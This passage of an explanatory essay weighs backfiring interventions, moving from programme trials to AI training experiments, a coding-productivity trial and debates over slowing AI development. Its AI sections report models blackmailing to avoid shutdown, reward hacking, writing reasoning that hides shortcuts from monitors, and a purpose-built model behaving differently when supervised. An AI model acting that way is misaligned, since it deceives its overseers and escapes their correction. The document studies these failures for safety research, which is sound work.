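They also describe seven common ways researchers respond to disappointing results. Researchers may leave the trial unpublished, search for a subgroup that benefited, or play up a minor favourable outcome. They may blame the trial's methods, the way staff delivered the programme, or the local conditions, or predict that benefits will appear later. Some of these explanations can be right, particularly if the researchers had planned to check them. But an excuse that keeps a programme going wastes money if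 the programme is useless and hurts more people if it is harmful.

Axford and colleagues suspect that established and politically important programmes are more likely to survive a bad trial because they are "too big to fail". If so, decision-makers are most reluctant to act where a harmful programme would affect the most people. Axford and colleagues suggest that funders set aside money to close down established programmes and to improve those worth saving.

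Much of their advice is for researchers to act before the results arrive: consider possible harms, check that the programme is practical, run a pilot so that the programme can fail while "the stakes are low", and agree on rules for stopping the main trial early. A pilot is good for finding practical problems such as poor recruitment, but it is usually too small to rule out moderate harm.

They also recommend discussing how staff delivered the programme before anyone sees the outcomes, and then looking at the outcomes without knowing which group is which. This makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. Before its trial begins, the school district could also write down how large a loss would lead it to stop the programme and how large a gain would lead it to expand the programme.

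## Experiments on AI training and AI tools: failures and reversals

The developers of an AI model can copy it, train one copy further, leave the other alone and give both the same test. This is close to teaching the same pupils both with and without a reading programme, which the school district can't do.

The models in this section are language models, which produce text and can also operate software. After a model has learned from a huge amount of text, developers shape its behaviour by training it on examples of good responses or by *reinforcement learning*, in which a grading process scores the model's responses and training makes high-scoring kinds more common. Developers want the model to behave well in every situation it meets, but they can measure its behaviour only in tests. A test score is therefore a surrogate outcome, like the extra heartbeats in the heart-rhythm trials, and training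 can improve the score without improving the behaviour it stands for.

### Training on cases like the test

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways of training models not to do this. Their main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and three kinds of scenario, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Without further training, it did so 22% of the time on average.

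Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved properly, but its rate of misbehavior fell only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the example responses also reasoned about ethics, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

This kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour on broader automated audits, which were less like the training examples. The same intervention, against the same comparator, therefore showed a benefit on one outcome and a null result on another. The null result may hide a small improvement, since Kutasov and colleagues also describe the training as working "without substantially reducing misalignment in general".

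They call such training risky because it makes the remaining problems harder to detect. Suppose a company delays the release of any model that misbehaves in more than 5% of test scenarios. A model that misbehaves in 22% of them would be held back, but after training on similar scenarios it might misbehave in only 3% and be released, even though its behaviour elsewhere has not changed. The training would not have made the model worse, but it could still do net harm by removing the warning.

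Another approach carried over much better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this material (a token is a word or part of one) matched the best result from 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also did best on overall misbehaviour in the audit. In the final step of preparation, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. The misbehaviour rate was 19% without that step and 1% with it. A team that had tried only the unrevised responses could easily have concluded that teaching a model to give ethical advice does almost nothing.

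In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In further tests, the benefits of training on constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues caution that they worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, and that their tests can't rule out misbehaviour in situations nobody has thought of.

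Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, meaning training for good behaviour, still "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is the team's general impression, not a measured effect, but Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate the weakness of its own methods. The report suggests that null results outside the test are common, and that the advice conversations did unusually well.

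### Penalising what a model writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of misbehaviour such as *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a model asked to fix a program might write code that passes the tests but leaves the fault in place.

In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

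An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest attempt at a task earns an average reward of 0.4 and a shortcut earns 0.9, but any response that mentions a shortcut loses 0.6. Suppose also that one round of training makes each kind of response more or less common in proportion to its reward.

| Kind of response | Average reward | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 50% | 43% |
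| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.3 | 30% | 19% |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.9 | 20% | 38% |

A developer who reads the reasoning would see shortcuts fall from 30% of responses to 19%, but the true rate rises from 50% to 57%. With the penalty, an honest attempt receives more reward than a shortcut that the model mentions, but a shortcut that it doesn't mention receives the most.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the general mechanism with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait equals the covariance between the trait and the reward, divided by the average reward. In the example, the average reward is 0.47. The covariance between reward and unmentioned shortcuts is 0.18 − 0.47 × 0.20, or 0.086. Dividing by 0.47 gives 0.18, the rise from 20% to 38%. A trait can spread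 without anyone deliberately rewarding it, as long as it occurs more often in responses that score well. When they trained language models with a common reinforcement learning method, the equation's estimates closely tracked the changes they observed.

*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) deliberately built a model that behaved differently when it believed someone was supervising it, then trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward that did not favour scheming. Across four training runs from the same starting point, the difference between supervised and unsupervised behaviour grew, and the model's reasoning more often treated oversight as an obstacle to manage. This was a harmful side effect in a purpose-built model, and it would be a reversal only if somebody had expected the training to reduce scheming.

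### How many shortcuts did the model take?

Google's figure, which rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, is the share of shortcuts that went unmentioned, not their number. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have more than tripled if the total number of shortcuts had stayed the same, but would have stayed about the same if the total had fallen by 69%.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) provides an indirect measure of the total number of shortcuts. In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during training. If shortcuts rose by the same proportion, every 100 at the start would become 126 at the end, with unmentioned ones rising from 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling from 89 to 80. That 10% fall in mentioned shortcuts is far smaller than the 61% fall in the associated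 terms, so these measures can't all be simple counts of the same thing.

Even if the total did rise, the penalty may not be the reason. The 26% compares the end of the run with its beginning, and shortcuts can become more common during training because they earn reward. In the invented example, they would have risen from 50% to 69% of responses without the penalty. With the penalty, the total rose only to 57%, but unmentioned shortcuts reached 38% instead of 28%. A comparison with the start of training would have missed the benefit of the lower total, even though the penalty also did harm by making unmentioned shortcuts more common.

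Google had a better comparator for what the model wrote. In a similar run without visible reasoning for the penalty to act on, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty suppressed the talk, but it doesn't show how the penalty affected the number of shortcuts. Google also did each run only once, and the penalised run was small and not part of any released model. If otherwise identical training runs typically differ by 5 percentage points on some measure, the difference between two of them has a 95% interval of about 14 points either way, no matter how many responses the researchers examine.

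The penalty made the model's reasoning a worse guide to its behaviour, which seriously harms anyone who relies on that reasoning. It may also have increased shortcuts, but this is unresolved. Nobody applied the penalty on purpose, so the result isn't strictly a reversal.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had already tried this deliberately in *CoT Monitoring*, published in March 2025. Its researchers added a monitor of the model's written reasoning to the training reward, and this improved the model's behaviour as long as the training pressure was low. With enough pressure, models learn to write reasoning that hides their intent, as the blogger thezvi explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. This comes closer to a true sign reversal, at least for the aim of keeping misbehaviour visible, because people expected the intervention to help and at first it did, so a short trial would have recorded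 only the benefit.

Written reasoning may become less useful even if nobody penalises it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model can work out shortcuts without writing them down, a fall in the number that appear in its written reasoning will be harder to interpret.

### Coding tools that slowed programmers down

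The best-known reversal involving AI comes from a randomised trial of programmers using AI coding tools, which METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Every programmer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between programmers could not explain the result.

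Before they started, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. When they were allowed to use it, they took 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to about 40% longer. Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

By the usual test this result counts as harm, but only just, with a P value of about 0.03. It deserves some extra doubt because most people expected a benefit. If a reader expected AI to cut the time by about 10%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, combining that expectation with the trial gives a 94% probability that AI slowed these programmers down. The best estimate of the slowdown becomes 12% instead of the trial's 19%. A true sign reversal is still the most likely explanation for these programmers, who were working on code they knew very well with the tools of early 2025. The trial provides little evidence about beginners or unfamiliar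 code.

METR began a second experiment with more programmers and newer tools in August 2025, but METR (2026) announced in February that the data were unreliable. Many programmers had declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR thinks this probably made the estimated speedup too small.

Suppose AI saves half of 100 programmers 30% of their time and makes no difference to the other half. The average saving is 15%. If 40 of the 50 who benefit refuse to join the trial because they don't want to work without AI, the average saving among the remaining 60 is 5%, and a small trial would probably produce a null result.

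But popularity doesn't prove a benefit. The programmers in the first trial also liked the tools, and were wrong about their own speed. *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, from VibecodedThis, reports an early 2026 METR survey in which technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable. They may be right, but their estimates call for the same caution, because the value of someone's work is even harder to judge than the time it takes.

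The blog post *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's view that AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much. Another blog post, *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), warns against claiming that the second experiment found an 18% productivity boost. The 2025 slowdown was probably real, but it involved tools that have since been replaced, so it is no longer a sensible estimate of AI's effect on programmers' speed, and METR's second experiment can't provide a new one.

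### From training runs to strategy

The table classifies the main results by comparator and outcome. "Worse" in the penalty rows describes a change during training that the penalty may not have caused.

| Intervention | Comparator | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on test-like scenarios | Same model without it | Misbehaviour in the test | Benefit |
| Training on test-like scenarios | Same model without it | Misbehaviour in broader audits | Null |
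| Training on ethical advice | Same model without it | Both of the above | Benefit |
| Penalty on written reasoning | Start of the same run | Share of shortcuts unmentioned | Worse |
| Penalty on written reasoning | Start of the same run | Signs of shortcuts in solutions | Worse |
| AI coding tools, early 2025 | Same programmers without AI | Time to finish a task | Harmful result |
| AI coding tools, from August 2025 | Programmers willing to work without AI | Time to finish a task | Unresolved |

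Researchers could fill in these rows because they had something to compare. METR could assign 246 tasks at random. Anthropic can train many copies of a model from the same starting point, measure each one and discard the failures before anybody uses them. Another run will often settle a doubtful result.

People who choose a strategy for AI have no control group. A government that slows AI development, or a company that decides to publish its safety research, can't see what would have happened otherwise, and the outcome it cares about may be decades away. Suppose an experiment shows that a kind of training reduces misbehaviour in a test from 22% to 3%. The lower score might reassure the company enough that it releases a more powerful model six months earlier, but the experiment can't show whether this happens, because there is no identical company that saw the higher score.

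## Which error matters more in AI strategy

People who want to reduce the risks of AI disagree about which kind of failure to guard against. Some worry most that their work will make a catastrophe more likely. Others worry that they will spend the little time left on something useless. A few think nobody can estimate whether such work helps or harms.

The rates of harm in medicine, crime prevention and website tests can't settle which error matters more in AI strategy. Researchers measured those rates by trying similar interventions many times and counting the results. A country passes its first law on advanced AI only once, and people may not find out whether they have kept control of AI until it is too late to change the law. The case for either worry therefore depends on assumptions about how companies and governments will behave.

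### How safety work could do harm

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks people overestimate how robustly good their actions are. He thinks the odds that an action does more good than harm are worse than 51 to 49, and expects those odds to get closer to even as people learn about more considerations. He still calls AI safety a great cause and works in it.

Some of Karnofsky's examples appear in *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks on how AI safety work can backfire. Research on making AI behave as intended might draw people away from a better method, or convince a company that it has solved a problem when it hasn't. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, suggests that a small group could use the same research to make AI obey them while they seized power. Karnofsky adds that a safety researcher might do harm just by annoying the wrong person.

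Other people in the field have suggested more ways that interventions could do harm. Safety research can make AI more useful and so speed up its development. Worries about safety also contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Campaigns can turn politicians against the cause. Strict control of AI systems could wrong them, if they have interests that matter morally.

Some measures reduce one danger by increasing another. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, points out in *Quotes* that a few AI companies are easier to regulate than many, but that having very powerful technology in the hands of a few companies is itself dangerous. Her interviewer adds that well-informed people put the chance of catastrophically losing control of AI anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Suppose a law would cut that risk by a tenth but add 1 percentage point to the risk that a small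 group seizes power. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 1 in 2 would expect the law to remove 5 points of risk and add 1, while someone who puts it at 1 in 1,000 would expect the law to do more harm than good, because it would remove only a hundredth of a point and add 1.

When a project is about as likely to harm as to help, it is valuable to find out which it would do before starting. Action can still be worthwhile at those odds, but they are also the starting point of an argument for trying less hard. People who push themselves towards a goal tend to interpret evidence in its favour and leave themselves little time to reconsider. Someone who works on malaria will often learn from disappointing results that they were wrong, but someone who works on the long-term effects of AI may never find out. The argument seems better as a warning against committing to one plan than against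 effort in general, since checking a plan for possible harm is also hard work.

### Solving the problems that leaders can see

The computer engineer Wei Dai makes a more specific argument, also in *Quotes*. He divides safety problems into legible ones, which company leaders and officials understand, and illegible ones, which they overlook or find obscure. His argument has four steps:

- Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow others to, while a legible problem remains unsolved.
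- They may well deploy it while illegible problems remain.
- Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward.
- Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the illegible problems.

If so, work on the most obvious problems has little value or does harm.

Suppose an AI has one visible problem and one hidden problem, and deploying it with either unsolved will cause a catastrophe. The chance that somebody has solved the hidden problem grows by 10 percentage points a year. Researchers will solve the visible problem in year 6, or in year 4 with extra work. The table shows the chance of a safe deployment.

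| What companies do | Without the extra work | With the extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until the visible problem is solved | 60% (year 6) | 40% (year 4) |
| Deploy in year 5 whatever happens | 0% | 50% |

The extra work loses 20 points if companies wait and gains 50 if they don't, so it does net harm only if they are more than 71% likely to wait. That threshold depends on how dangerous the visible problem is. If the problem had only a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the threshold would fall to about 33%.

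Companies sometimes wait, as Anthropic did when it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). But the company called this delay very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If known problems delay deployment by weeks rather than years, solving them early doesn't take much time away from hidden problems.

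Wei Dai's argument is more convincing for problems that companies must solve to sell their products, because companies will work on those anyway. It also suggests that researchers could do more good by showing leaders a problem they have overlooked, which might delay deployment and get people working on the problem.

### The climbing argument

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that even successful safety work can do harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, so she would fall further, and it would be kinder to refuse. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

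1. A safety failure will certainly occur. They suggest defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety work raises the level of power that we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do things that we expect to make the world worse.

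Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false.

A simple model shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose AI gains one unit of power a year, and its first failure does as much damage as the power it has by then. The yearly chance of failure is 20% without safety work, 10% with modest safety work and 2% with excellent safety work. The table gives the expected damage from the first failure for different lengths of time that AI remains dangerous.

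| Safety work | Danger lasts 10 years | Danger lasts 20 years | Danger never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 4.7 | 5 |
| Modest | 3.0 | 6.4 | 10 |
| Excellent | 1.0 | 3.3 | 50 |

If the danger never ends, failure is certain and safety work makes that failure worse, which is the argument's conclusion. If the danger lasts 10 years, all safety work helps. If it lasts 20 years, modest safety work is worse than none, and only excellent safety work helps.

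Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve fast enough to escape the argument. Safety measures depend on fallible people, and near-perfect safety requires precision, while causing damage doesn't. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, a brief lapse could be disastrous. These are good reasons to think the risk will never reach zero, but failure may still be avoidable. A risk that starts at 10% a year and halves every year has only about a 19% chance of ever leading to failure.

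The second premise is also doubtful because it ranks outcomes by the *first* failure. If failures don't stop AI development, work that halves the yearly chance of failure also halves the total damage. Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar objection, about a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first attack bigger, but it is obviously right if the other two attacks will happen anyway. They answer that nobody can be sure of the later attacks, and that the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. With AI, though, protecting the town means more safety work, which is what the argument is against. The argument therefore works only if an early failure would lead people to stop building more powerful AI, or at least to slow down a lot.

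They concede that the terrorist case needs to be weighed carefully, and that ordinary measures to limit damage can be worthwhile. They also accept that some measures both prevent and soften a failure, like handles on the cliff that the climber could grab as she fell. The argument therefore counts most against safety work that lets companies build more powerful AI without making its failures less harmful or much less likely.

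### When a wasted attempt is the bigger loss

People who expect very powerful AI soon tend to worry more about waste. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, perhaps by early 2028 if nothing slows development. Jurkovic argues that most non-technical people in AI safety are following plans unlikely to pay off within 6 to 12 months, and that they should instead press AI companies or California to slow development, or Congress if a serious enough incident occurs. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and also wants a pause.

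A null result matters more when there is no time for another attempt. Suppose a project takes two years and has a 20% chance of success. A team with ten years can try five projects, which gives it a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. If the first fails, the chance is still 59%. A team with two years can try only one, so if that project fails, it has no chance left to succeed.

But a short deadline also makes harm harder to undo. If a rushed campaign turns lawmakers against regulation, the campaigners won't have time to win them back. Forecasts that only a year or two remains may be wrong, and then the damage to the campaigners' reputation could last much longer than the predicted emergency.

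Holding back from safety work for fear of doing harm is also risky, because companies will keep developing AI whether or not anyone works on making it safe. Defenders of safety research compare the choice to preparing for a complicated board game. One team spends an hour studying the rules, while the other throws the rulebook away and watches television. Neither team gets feedback before the game, and some of the first team's ideas may be bad, but most people would still bet on the first team. On this view, planned safety work only has to do better than improvising.

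That argument is persuasive for private study but less so for published research, because other people can use published findings to build more powerful AI, whereas a team that studies the rules of a game doesn't make the game harder. Researchers can reduce this risk by checking each finding for specific dangers before they release it.

### Can anyone estimate the sign?

*Quotes* expresses doubt that anyone can weigh the good and bad effects precisely enough to say whether a project helps or harms on balance, except by making an arbitrary choice. One reason is *unawareness*, meaning that the result may depend on possibilities nobody has thought of. The possibilities people have thought of are also vague. For example, "AI takes over" could describe a world of suffering, an empty one, or one run by AIs wiser than we are.

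People who hold this view replace the usual expected value with an *imprecise expected value*, which is the range of expected values they get from every set of probabilities and values that seems reasonable. They prefer one option to another only if it does better under every set. If it does better under some and worse under others, they suspend judgement.

Suppose a project lowers the chance that AI takes over by 2 percentage points and raises the chance that people stay in charge by the same amount. A future run by people might be worth anything from 20 to 100, since people could rule badly, and a future run by AI anything from 0 to 40. The project's expected value then ranges from 0.02 × (20 − 40) = −0.4 to 0.02 × (100 − 0) = +2. The range would be wider if the project might also speed up AI and make a takeover more likely.

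Taking the middle of each range gives an expected value of +0.8, and many people would go ahead on that basis. Supporters of the imprecise approach reply that nothing justifies choosing the middle. The known considerations may be a biased sample, because people notice what interests them and what their friends discuss. For the same reason, supporters don't assume that the unknown good and bad effects cancel out.

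The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill disagree. They think no plausible amount of imprecision would undermine the case for trying to improve the long-term future, including by reducing the risk from AI. Another objection is that vague doubts shouldn't outweigh a clear benefit, just as a firefighter shouldn't delay over what might happen if the wall gets wet. On this view, people should suspend judgement only when there are specific, convincing stories about both harm and benefit. The sceptics answer that this is often the case in AI safety. In one exchange, the two sides seemed to differ mainly over how much of the research has a serious downside.

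Inaction has unknown effects too, so suspending judgement isn't a reason to do nothing. If neither option is better for the world as a whole, people can still decide on other grounds, such as the safety of people alive today.

The argument is strongest when the outcome is the value of the entire future. Someone who wants to stop AI from killing people in the next 20 years doesn't need to know whether AIs would eventually run the galaxy better than we would. They still have to ask whether a project will speed up AI, but that question is narrower and evidence can help answer it.

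### A mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days

These arguments apply to one measure in a recent proposal for a US law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, government power to control the pace of AI, and a limit on how far AI can speed up its own development. Under that limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new and much more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and an agency could extend the wait. An earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), argued for slower progress so that efforts to prevent harm could keep up.

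The proposed wait would help if it delayed dangerous AI, people used the extra time to make AI safer, and a less careful developer did not take the lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the wait but wants it to be longer. Lifland, who works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, estimates that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

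Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, consider such a delay far too short, since Amodei had hoped slowing down might gain a year or two. In their calculation, research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. They calculated the delay with a model from the AI Futures Project, so their result isn't independent of Lifland's.

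How people use a delay may matter more than the delay itself. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on making AI more capable. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 75%, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts it to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. The model doesn't include a waiting period, and its starting probabilities are assumptions, but it gives little reason to expect much from a delay that doesn't lead to more safety research.

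The wait could also have no effect if companies get around it. They might improve their models in steps too small to trigger the rule, or run forbidden research on unmonitored computers. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that regulators can't enforce such a limit without audited data on how companies use their computing power. An alternative is to cap the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, which would slow them immediately. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge the cap to be about as good as the wait or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

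Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares this to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland, by contrast, thinks the experiment is useful practice.

#### How the wait could backfire

A company or country that waits might lose its lead to a less careful one. A law would stop US companies from overtaking each other, but it wouldn't bind China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the US can slow down without losing its lead because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Parrack considers ways this could fail, such as China pooling its computing power or getting around export controls. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and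 colleagues (2026) add that a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal.

Suppose the wait gives safety researchers four extra months, and each month of good work reduces the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point, for a total reduction of 2 points. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the wait puts in the lead a developer whose AI is 20 points more likely to cause a catastrophe, which adds 1 point to the overall risk. The wait then lowers the risk by 1 point on balance. But if companies waste the four months, the wait raises the risk by 1 point.

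The wait might also reassure people too much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful companies can make the risks very small. If Amodei's claim is wrong and politicians believe a short wait has dealt with the problem, they may put off needed stronger measures.

A stricter rule could stop companies from training the next model during the wait. According to *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), companies would then submit fewer versions for testing. Better training methods would also accumulate, and progress could jump when training resumed.

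Some critics of slowing down fear a much larger loss. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) thinks that a pause would probably scare off investors and end rapid progress, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. This is an argument against a full pause, and a delay of a few months is much less likely to scare investors away. Leicht (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. He calls halting AI and restarting from a worse position a blunder, but is more open to adjusting the speed. He warns that if nobody works out how to do this properly, policymakers will adopt a flawed version.

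#### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that the plan imposes fixed costs, which large companies can absorb and small ones can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). In October, Sacks had said that some ideas in a bill drafted by Anthropic could be reasonable if they applied only to the leading companies (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*). He objected that the bill's threshold for computing power would eventually cover many start-ups.

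Some supporters of regulation, like its opponents, are suspicious of Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulating AI but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it down, and questions whether the industry should police itself.

The objection about costs is stronger against mandatory audits than against the wait, which costs a start-up nothing unless it builds a model much more capable than existing ones. The wait could still protect the leaders if a challenger with a better model had to wait while they continued their research with older ones. But Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause carelessly, and a company that wanted only protection would be unlikely to ask for either. Exempting small companies would answer Sacks, but VandeHei and Allen point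 out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify.

#### What people could see early

Nobody could observe directly whether the wait had prevented a catastrophe. But within a year or so, regulators could look for signs that it was working, doing nothing or backfiring.

| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Companies move staff and computing power to safety research | Helping |
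| Tests during the wait find serious faults that shorter tests missed | Helping |
| Auditors can't tell which models companies use for research | Doing nothing |
| Companies split upgrades into steps too small to trigger the rule | Doing nothing |
| Chinese models catch up faster than before | Backfiring |
| Politicians cite the wait as a reason to drop stronger measures | Backfiring |

These signs are imperfect because there is no comparison country. Chinese models might catch up for reasons unrelated to the law, for instance. Regulators would learn more if they recorded the pace of progress before the law took effect and decided in advance what evidence would make them change the law.

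A wait of 60 to 90 days seems more likely to do too little than to do serious harm, because it is short and lawmakers could repeal the rule if rivals began to catch up. A slowdown of several years by one country would be much riskier. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

### Which error to watch for in each kind of work

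Harm deserves more attention than waste when it is irreversible, when it affects many people, and when people would notice it late. Waste deserves more attention when people can quickly stop a harmful project, or when a useless one would take the place of the only attempt they have time for. The entries below are judgements based on the arguments above.

| Kind of work | Can people undo it? | Scale | Speed of feedback | Error to watch for |
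|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying a training method on an unreleased model | Yes | One model | Days or weeks | Waste |
| Using that method in a released model | Partly | Possibly millions of users | Weeks, or much longer for hidden faults | Harm |
| Publishing research that could make AI more capable | No | Every developer | Often years | Harm |
| Auditing companies' computing power | Mostly | A few companies | Months | Waste |
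| Asking a company to slow down | Mostly | One company | Weeks or months | Waste |
| Campaigning in public | Partly | A country | Months or years | Harm |
| A national wait of 60 to 90 days | Mostly | A few companies at first | Months for the delay, years for the risk | Waste |
| A halt of several years by one country | Not if rivals take the lead | The world | Years | Harm |
| Permanent new government powers | Rarely | A country | Years | Harm |

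A research programme can be harder to stop than it looks, because people who earn their living from it have reasons to defend it and outsiders may struggle to judge whether it is useful. This weakens the argument for continuing uncertain research on the grounds that stopping a programme is easier than starting one. Karnofsky makes a related point that people often support government powers to keep options open, but can't choose who will be in office to use them.

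Which error matters more can also change as a project grows. A company that tries a new training method on an unreleased model should worry mainly about giving up on the method too soon, because it can delete a model that turns out badly. Before it releases the model to millions of people, it should look much harder for harm, including harm that the original test couldn't detect.
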